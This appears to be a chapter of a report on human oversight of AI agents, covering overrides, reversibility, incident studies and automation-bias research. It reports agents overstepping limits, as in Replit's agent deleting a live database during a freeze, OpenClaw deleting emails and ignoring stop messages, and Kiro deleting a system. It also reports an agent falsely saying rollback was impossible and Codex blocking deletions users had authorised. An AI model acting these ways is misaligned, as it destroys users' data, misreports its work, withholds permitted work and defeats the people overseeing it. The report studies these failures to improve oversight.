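A person with only a few seconds to override an output may not understand a warning, and one with a split second may be unable to press the button at all. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, as when a stop button is broken or a workplace ignores whatever the overseer does.

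An effective override also requires self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. That person may have the right screen, training and button and still be unable to use them when an override is needed.

An override can be effective even when the person using it has bad intentions. A racist who lowers the scores of Black applicants in a university's admissions system is overriding its outputs effectively, although the oversight is terrible. For a tool that handles only its user's own affairs, it would be odd to make the override depend on the user's motives. When the decision affects other people, the institution has to care about who holds the override as well as whether it works.

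According to Sterz and colleagues, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that gives an employee a nominal override may therefore hold that person responsible for something they could not have prevented. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These perceptions do not establish how much responsibility the participants actually had.

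### Meaningful human control

A related idea, *meaningful human control*, comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners want such weapons to stay under meaningful human control, but the phrase has no agreed legal meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a human presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to an attack without meaningfully controlling it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a human may be ineffective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

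Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if they did. They illustrate failed tracking with a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. *Tracing* requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one human involved in the system's design or use who was in a position to take responsibility for it.

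A system can meet these conditions without giving its user an override. Suppose the translator with the injury lets her tool confirm appointments at setting five. If the tool stops accepting evening meetings when she starts an evening class, and she understands what she has delegated, it may be under meaningful human control even though she cannot retract any of its messages. Conversely, a clerk may be able to reject any credit score but approve them all by reflex, and the system may still track nothing that the bank or its customers care about.

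The reasons relevant to meaningful human control can belong to designers, lawmakers or others instead of the user, and a system under such control can still pursue bad goals. This kind of control is hard to test for in a product because people must first agree on whose reasons count. An override is easier to check because a tester can trigger it and see what happens.

The account also addresses who is responsible when a person cannot override a system, which a test of the button would miss. Aircraft have collision avoidance systems, which pilots normally follow in a split-second emergency but can override. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the view that pilots have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who fails to check and then cannot avoid a collision can be responsible because of that earlier failure. If nobody could reasonably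 have discovered the problem from the cockpit, responsibility may lie with the designers or inspectors. By the same reasoning, the email tool's owner should find out whether the Stop button works before a reply goes wrong.

### The trouble with "everything"

Almost no useful tool lets a person override everything it produces. A recruiter who sees the best 20 of 500 applicants can change their order, but she cannot reverse the rejection of someone whose application she never saw. Sterz and colleagues suggest that selecting outputs for review can help overseers, because they can examine a smaller number more carefully. In hiring, for example, a second tool could identify the applicants whom the first had obviously assessed fairly and leave the rest to a person. The recruiter could then override decisions more effectively for the applicants she reviews, but she could not override the others,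 including any that the second tool misjudged. She could also check a random sample of those others to see how often the selection goes wrong, but this would not catch every mistake.

Intermediate steps cause a different problem. In one of Yan's cases, a coding agent's software gave the model the user's sign-in email address, which ended up in ten saved changes to the project. The user had not known the agent had access to it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

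Agents can also delegate work to other agents, often called sub-agents. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI system. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The person can reject the final answer but cannot correct the specialist's part without knowing the specialist exists. Instructions can also fail to take effect when they are passed between tasks. One of Yan's complainants had explicitly agreed to let a second task review some work, but the software blocked the review because the consent arrived through another task's output instead of directly from the user.

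It is reasonable to require that people can find out which outputs take effect outside the tool, and that someone can override each of them. For hidden intermediate steps, it is usually more practical to restrict the agent's access beforehand. For example, if an agent cannot open a folder of passwords, its user does not have to check whether it read them.

### Each output and their sum

Even a complete list of outputs might not be enough. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Whenever it declines a meeting, it does so for a sensible reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar sender. But students tend to ask at short notice, so it declines their requests disproportionately often, even though the leader considers supervising students one of her main duties. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times,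 each time for a plausible reason, and the confidential work spreads much further than she would have allowed.

Checking each refusal may not help when the mistake is in the overall pattern. Suppose 10 of the week's 50 requests come from students, and the agent declines eight of these and eight of the other 40. The leader could read all 16 refusals, find each one reasonable, and still turn away 80% of the students and 20% of everyone else. To override the pattern, she has to compare the two rates and change the rule behind them.

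Baum and colleagues argue that people should do part of this work in advance. The leader would write down what the agent is for, what it may do, which commitments matter and when it must hand a case back to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she would inspect the results and revise the instructions. This would let her steer the agent without having to approve every email, a requirement that would defeat the purpose of having it. But she may take a week to realise that short notice works against students. By then the students have made other plans, so the revised instructions help only the next group.

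Overriding a pattern also takes more thought than overriding one output. Herrmann ranks interventions by mental effort. Rejecting a single decision is among the easiest, changing a rule for future cases is harder, and influencing several connected cases while watching for side effects is hardest. He derived this ranking from a psychological theory and did not test it, but it fits the group leader's problem. She could refuse one email in a second, while writing a fair rule for short-notice meetings might take her an afternoon.

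### Who holds the override

The user, the user's employer, the company that operates the tool and the people it affects may all want a different result. Claude Code is an example of how a tool can accommodate some of these interests. In its automatic mode, which has replaced most permission prompts, a separate program checks the agent's actions. Anthropic says it intends this program never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. An organisation can add similar rules for actions it never wants the agent to take, even at an employee's request.

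Under Anthropic's rules, users can still decide to send the file, but they can no longer leave that decision to the agent in automatic mode. Running the command themselves is the more precise override because it affects one action and leaves the check in place for the rest. Changing mode is more convenient for many such commands, but it also removes the check from actions the user was not thinking about. An employer that wants to prevent the transfer altogether has to restrict what the employee's own account can do, because a rule for the agent does not stop the employee from running the command.

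In some of Yan's cases, OpenAI's Codex desktop app refused to delete files that users had explicitly told it to delete, even though they had given it full access and told it never to ask for approval. The only explanation was "blocked by policy", which did not name a rule, and users had no way to approve the deletion. One user took the app's code apart and found that a hidden setting overruled the visible one. A company may have good reasons to block a deletion, but users who cannot tell whose rule is stopping them do not know whom to ask or what to change.

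Several people can easily share the power to refuse an action, because it goes ahead only if nobody objects. Amazon's cloud business normally required two people to approve a change to its live systems, so either could refuse it. In December 2025 an engineer assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's unusually broad permissions, which let it bypass the second approval. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, taking a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

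Sharing the power to edit an output is difficult because two people can want different replacements and only one can take effect. Whoever has authority over the decision should normally choose. A translator should decide how to answer a friend, and an employer can decide whether its code is shared outside the company. When a decision mainly affects someone else, neither the user nor the employer clearly has the right to settle it alone.

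People who are affected by an agent but don't use it often have no control over it at all. In another incident that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent was exploring what it could do with a booking system and removed a stranger from a waiting list. When asked to reverse this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place. The agent's user could at least ask for a correction, but the stranger had no connection to the agent and no means of overriding it.

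## Actions that cannot be undone

Taking someone's name off a waiting list is a small change to a database, but once other people have moved up, putting the name back may not restore that person's place. *Reversibility* is how fully and easily someone can undo an action's effects. It depends on how much money and work the undo takes, how long it remains possible, how much damage it leaves, and whether other people have already acted on the result.

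### From a scratch file to a lost database

These examples run roughly from the easiest action to undo to the hardest:

| Action | Cost of undoing it | Time limit | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a scratch file | a keystroke | usually until the editor closes | nothing |
| Moving an email to the trash | a click | often about 30 days | a reply that went out late |
| Deleting a database that has a backup | minutes to days of work | as long as the backup exists | the outage, and a gap since the last backup |
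| Sending an email | a correction or an apology | usually none once it has left | whatever the recipient learned or did |
| Leaking a password | a new password | until someone uses the old one | anything an intruder copied or changed |
| Deleting a database that has no backup | re-entering the records by hand, if anyone can | none | most of the loss |

The order holds only for typical cases. How bad an action is and how hard it is to reverse are separate questions. A new password takes a minute to set and stops further break-ins, but it does not retrieve the records an intruder has already copied. If the password belonged to an empty test account, the leak hardly matters. A thank-you note can't be unsent any more than a promise of a refund can, but nobody worries about it.

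Undoing some actions also requires another person's consent. A customer who receives a refund by mistake may have already spent it. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that submits a completed filing to a public office. The sender can reverse the filing only through a formal cancellation or an appeal. The agent files in seconds, but the office handles the reversal at its usual pace and may refuse it.

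### How software makes actions reversible

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to merge duplicate customer accounts, update the shop's website and email the affected customers. Programmers can make parts of this job reversible in several ways, but none of these methods covers everything.

The website's code is probably under *version control*, so a system such as Git stores a version of the project whenever someone saves one. A programmer can compare the agent's edits with the previous version and go back to it. Edits made between two saved versions may be lost, and the system does not cover files outside the project, such as the customer records. If the agent saves a password in the project, removing it later leaves it in the old version and in every copy that colleagues have downloaded, so the shop has to change the password.

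The shop can protect its customer records by taking a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole database at one moment. Suppose it takes one every midnight, the agent ruins the records at 11:00, and someone notices at noon. Restoring the snapshot removes the damage but also twelve hours of genuine orders. Many databases also log each change, so an administrator can restore the snapshot and replay the log up to 10:59. The shop then loses only the last hour. Replit, a company whose coding agent builds and runs software for its customers, documents this kind of restore for live databases. A snapshot doesn't help if the agent can delete it too, as happened when a coding agent erased the PocketOS database and its backups together.

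A *database transaction* groups several changes so that the database applies all of them or none. For example, to merge two customer accounts, an agent must move the orders, add up the store credit and delete the second account. If the program puts these steps in one transaction and the second step fails, the database discards the first. This protection ends when the program commits the transaction, which makes the changes final. It also covers only the database, so it cannot undo an email that the agent sent halfway through.

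After the commit, the shop can take a *compensating action*, a new action meant to offset the old one. If the agent merged the accounts of two people who share a name, the shop can create a second account, return the credit and apologise. But one customer may already have seen the other's address, and no later step can make it private again. Compensation can also fail or do more harm, as when the coding agent reversed its own edits without checking for unsaved work.

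The emails are harder to repair, so the shop may prefer *delayed sending*. This works like setting four of the email tool, perhaps with an hour to object instead of a minute. An objection stops an email before it is sent, so there is nothing to reverse. The delay helps only if somebody checks during that hour, and it does not suit urgent messages such as login codes.

In a *trial run*, or dry run, the program lists what it would do without doing it. OpenClaw (2026), the open-source agent from the experiment with students, added a trial run for its own updates in February, which previews the changes without installing anything or restarting. The shop could similarly read a list of proposed merges before the agent makes them. However, the list cannot undo a merge, and it can be out of date by the time the agent starts work. A trial on a few sample accounts may also not show how the agent behaves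 with 50,000.

All of these arrangements have to be in place before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, a store of temporary files. The agent deleted an entire section of the drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The researchers conclude that whether an action can be undone depends on what the agent is permitted to do, and that an interface cannot add reversibility afterwards. They are right that the safeguard must come first, but it need not be part of the agent. A backup on a separate drive would have saved the files even though the agent was allowed to delete the originals.

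On a personal website, Nakrani argues that the right amount of autonomy depends only on how hard an agent's actions are to undo, and therefore advises engineers to make more actions reversible through trial runs, staging areas and limits. The advice is sensible, but the principle is too simple, because undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. If a hospital restores its appointment system after a day's outage, patients will still have missed a day of treatment.

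### Failures in the public record

Wang and colleagues' study of 695 incidents is the broadest collection of cases in which people could not stop or repair what an AI system did. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, began with two public repositories of reported harms and controversies involving AI, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 records.

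They then checked every candidate against its news reports and excluded 255. In 135 of these the system was not an agent, in 52 it had caused no actual failure or harm, and in 68 the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants. To check for missed incidents, they screened 280 of the records the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the two repositories contain around 230 further incidents, though all 23 fitted the existing categories.

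Two of the researchers developed those categories from 200 of the incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. The result was 12 failure modes, and one incident can involve several. The last column counts cases in which the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
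| Unclear provenance | They cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | They cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | They cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what they thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
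| No timely intervention | People see the problem but have no real chance to prevent its effects | 60 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human does not work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People cannot undo the action or correct the outcome | 42 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or its user's wishes over time | 56 | 13 |
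| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support or judgment | 54 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that a tool's configuration shapes what people can know, see, stop and undo. They use "configuration" to mean how much the agent does between the points where a person is involved, whether any of those points comes before the consequential step, and whether anyone can reverse the effect. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. An agent that could only report would have given him a list.

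The egg example is convincing, but the study did not test the finding directly by giving the same model the same task under different configurations, as the researchers themselves propose. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so newer products may explain some of the differences. All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but this does not establish Wang and colleagues' claim that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures rather than whether it fails. Lower autonomy could still make failures less frequent, just as seat belts prevent many injuries even though drivers suffer every kind of injury with and without them.

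Of the 42 failed attempts to intervene, 25 involved systems with low autonomy, most often a chatbot that carried on after a user objected. Users of the companion app Replika, for example, reported that it continued making sexual advances after they had explicitly rejected them. With more autonomous systems, the effects could accumulate while people tried to stop the system. An Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake even as staff tried to stop it, and stopping it could not call back technicians who were already on the road.

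People who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through a second device, an administrator or the police. A ban typed into the conversation is only another request, which the model may not follow. Many products also had no setting between full operation and shutdown. When Figma's design tool repeatedly reproduced Apple's Weather app, the company disabled the whole feature.

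The incidents come from press reports, so they probably overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and events in English-speaking countries, and they rarely include mistakes that companies caught internally. Neither repository records how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether anyone could undo the result. Researchers have to work this out from news stories, which sometimes disagree. The study includes the deletions at Replit and in Summer Yue's inbox and the outage at Amazon, and other sources change the account of each.

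### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted his live production database, which held real records.

When Lemkin asked, the agent answered that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. He tried a rollback and recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. SaaStr later wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. This makes the second explanation a good one, since a language model can produce a confident answer about a feature it has no information on.

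In a post that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. He said that Replit kept backups and that customers could restore a whole project with one click. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a test version could not reach live data. It also announced a mode in which the agent only plans, promised an investigation and offered Lemkin a refund.

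Lemkin had no way to block the deletion. He tried to prevent it with a freeze, but the freeze was only text in a prompt. He could undo the deletion, though after the agent's answer he could easily have decided not to try. Replit's separation of databases guards against such deletions better than a more strongly worded freeze would have, because it does not depend on the model following instructions.

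### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started deleting emails without approval, and she had to get to her computer to stop it. According to her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens the conversation history to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

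A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

Yue might have stopped the agent by sending only the word "stop". PC Gamer quotes a reply telling her that this would have aborted the task. She had typed longer phrases, and she accepted that she had made a "rookie mistake". The closest thing to an account from OpenClaw's developers is a set of release notes from the following days, in which OpenClaw (2026) lists two of her phrases, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", among those that now halt a task. The OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) had announced the release by 25 February. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping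 a run* now also includes her remaining phrase, "stop don't do anything". By default, any other message sent during a task only steers the agent when it next calls the model.

Yue therefore lacked a usable way to stop the deletions. The chat had a stop command, but Yue did not know its exact wording, and someone watching their email disappear is unlikely to look it up. The new stop phrases help people who happen to type one of them, but a Stop button would remove the need to guess.

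It is less clear that Yue was also unable to undo the deletions. Wang and colleagues say that more than 200 emails were irreversibly deleted, but a note in one of the commands in the screenshot refers to "trash", and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, based on a single press report that its editors added four months later. Unless the agent also emptied the trash, Yue could probably have recovered most of her messages.

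### The outage involving Kiro

The December 2025 outage, in which Amazon's Kiro agent deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud system, lasted 13 hours, according to the *Financial Times*. GeekWire reports that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. A senior employee of the cloud business told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and that the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

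Amazon published a rebuttal describing the event as a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 geographic regions. The service, Cost Explorer, lets customers track their spending, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a role with the wrong access rights, and argued that the same error could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand. The company also denied that a second event had affected its cloud business. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

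The dispute is mostly about blame. Amazon told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Those permissions explain why nobody had to approve the deletion, but not why the agent chose to delete the environment to fix a bug. A person with the same access could have done the same, but many engineers would have hesitated. When newspapers linked AI to outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the company again blamed user error and acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread too far.

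In this case no second person had the power to refuse. Amazon's remedy confirms this, since the company now requires peer review before anyone gets access to production systems. The deletion was reversible in that the service came back, but customers in the region could not use it in the meantime.

### Eight actions in a thousand

Anthropic has estimated how often agents do something irreversible, which stories like these do not show. In its sample of nearly a million tool calls, drawn from its customers' software in late 2025 and early 2026, about 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. The company's example is an email to a customer.

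Anthropic's model Claude made these judgments from the instructions and conversation before each call. Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Some of the calls were probably tests, in which an "email to a customer" reaches nobody. This would make the estimate too high. But the sample leans towards programming, so the share is probably higher among agents that do other work.

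Anthropic also could not link separate calls into sessions, so it had to judge each call on its own. Suppose an agent deletes a backup and then the database. Deleting the backup loses no data while the database exists, and deleting the database looks reversible to anyone who assumes there is a backup. Each call could be judged harmless, although together they destroy the data.

If the 0.8% estimate applied to a run of 1,000 actions, the expected number of irreversible actions would be 8. If each action also had the same independent chance of being irreversible, the run would have about a 99.97% chance of including at least one. For a run of 100 actions, the chance would be about 55%.

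Independence is a poor assumption, because the actions in a run share a task, a set of permissions and often a mistake. An agent that sends appointment reminders does something irreversible at almost every step, while one that edits code on a programmer's computer may never do so. If 800 of the 1,000 actions are irreversible in one run out of every 100, and none are in the other 99, the average is still eight per run. But a single misunderstanding in that one run could affect all 800. This happened with Yue's agent, which applied one wrong idea to message after message.

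Most irreversible actions do no harm. Most emails to customers, for example, are ones their senders wanted to send. But even a small share of mistakes can matter when the total is large. A company with 10,000 runs of 1,000 actions each might take about 80,000 irreversible actions. If one in 100 of those were a mistake, the company would make about 800 mistakes it could not undo. A few of them might do more harm than all its reversible errors combined.

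Because irreversible actions are a small share of the total, an agent that asked its user only before those actions would interrupt about eight times in 1,000 actions on average, leaving the user much more time to consider each request. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer to the people deciding. tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026) argues that controls should depend on how hard an action is to undo. A system that treats all actions alike will either delay easily undone actions until it is useless or let through actions that are hard to undo.

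Actions that cannot be undone can be difficult to recognise. The agent that erased the PocketOS database was doing a routine job in a test environment. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that the company had obtained for managing web addresses, but the token also allowed it to delete live data.

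## Whether people override when they should

More time to consider an agent's requests helps only if the user refuses the bad ones. People can make the mistake of accepting an output they should have replaced or replacing one they should have accepted. Most research on these two mistakes is about tools that give advice. There are fewer studies of people approving an agent's actions, and they are more recent.

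### Bad advice accepted, good advice refused

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors that it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, like a pilot who relies on cockpit alerts and stops looking for trouble. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite information that contradicts it, like a doctor who orders an unnecessary invasive test. Time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely too much on a tool.

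*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes. Some people knowingly accept less accurate results to have some control over them.

Both tendencies affect how well people and AI perform together compared with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that made this comparison. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results largely reflect how well people choose between accepting and overriding it.

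They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary within a group. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone. One experiment used the same kind of screen and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, two of which show how this happens:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
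|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled. Across the experiments as a whole, people and AI together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the tool.

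In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat the exercise for generative AI, covering 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (by 0.35). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The second comparison is also strict, because it assumes that someone could have known in advance whether to rely on the person or the AI.

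People did better in a real workplace that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

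The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Those decisions had changed after the tool arrived, so the workers were not simply ignoring it. But they followed the score less often when it differed from what the tool should have displayed, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the call they had taken and the family's records. Most of the errors were small, and the study does not measure whether the workers' decisions turned out better for the children.

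### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Doctors in a 2025 trial were easier to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

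Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Despite their training and their freedom to ignore the tool, doctors given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given unchanged advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

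The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without help.

Experience protects people to some extent. In a study that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly was:

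| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in an ordinary clinic, because the experiment first built up the radiologists' trust and then made 30% of the suggestions wrong. But although all of these radiologists could usually rate a mammogram correctly, even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

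Refusing good advice is harder to notice, because nobody investigates a good answer that a doctor did not use. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model improves doctors' diagnoses. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

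The doctors with access therefore had a source of better answers but gained almost nothing from it. They may have overruled good answers, asked the wrong questions or not asked at all. Only the first of these is a mistaken override, and the scores do not show how often it happened.

Telling people to be more suspicious of AI in general might make them accept fewer wrong outputs only by making them reject more correct ones. They need to know which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to show them. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating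 was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the general figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 points higher, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot separate the effects of the two signals. The traffic light may also work less well outside the laboratory, because a second model can fairly easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted but may share the mistakes that the first model makes by itself.

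### One dangerous command among many

At a permission prompt, a person judges an action rather than a piece of advice, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day. Anthropic tested how well people judge them before it made the automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

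They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

If commands had needed approval from both a person and the check, 943 of the 1,053 would have failed, only six more than with the check alone. The people caught almost nothing that the check had missed, so they were a poor second line of defence as well as a poor first one.

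Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. Repetition probably explains much of this decline, but it cannot explain why testers let five out of six dangerous commands through at the start, when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to a computer that was not theirs.

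That is the main weakness of the setting. Developers might check more carefully if their own database were at risk, or less carefully if they had a deadline. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the agent and advertises the new default partly by saying that customers who adopted it produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant confirmation requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

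A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped. At Gusto, a software company that is an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions have at least one block, but it is unclear how many of those blocks were mistaken.

Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern as the experiment. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with the automated check, 2.4% did. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the gap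 may partly reflect different users and tasks.

### What the automated check changes

Claude Code's check is mainly meant to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval.

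Manual prompts let the user refuse any action the agent proposes, whereas with the check, the user mostly hears about actions the check has already blocked and can sometimes allow them. If the check wrongly allows a command, the command runs without anyone being asked to approve it. The user can still interrupt the agent or reverse the effects if they notice in time.

Manual prompts gave people in the experiment very little protection, since they approved most of the dangerous commands anyway. The prompts would give more protection to a developer who reads and understands every one. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment does not show whether people would review those actions any better, because the testers had no live systems to protect.

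### Prompts, plans and interruptions

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove that they are inattentive, although it is often taken as a sign of it. If five requests in every thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. The experiment is much better evidence, because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes, in language the user can follow, the many steps the agent intends to take before it does the work. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is seldom why they would reject a shell command. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore suggests that people give plans more thought, but it does not show that they find more of the dangerous ones.

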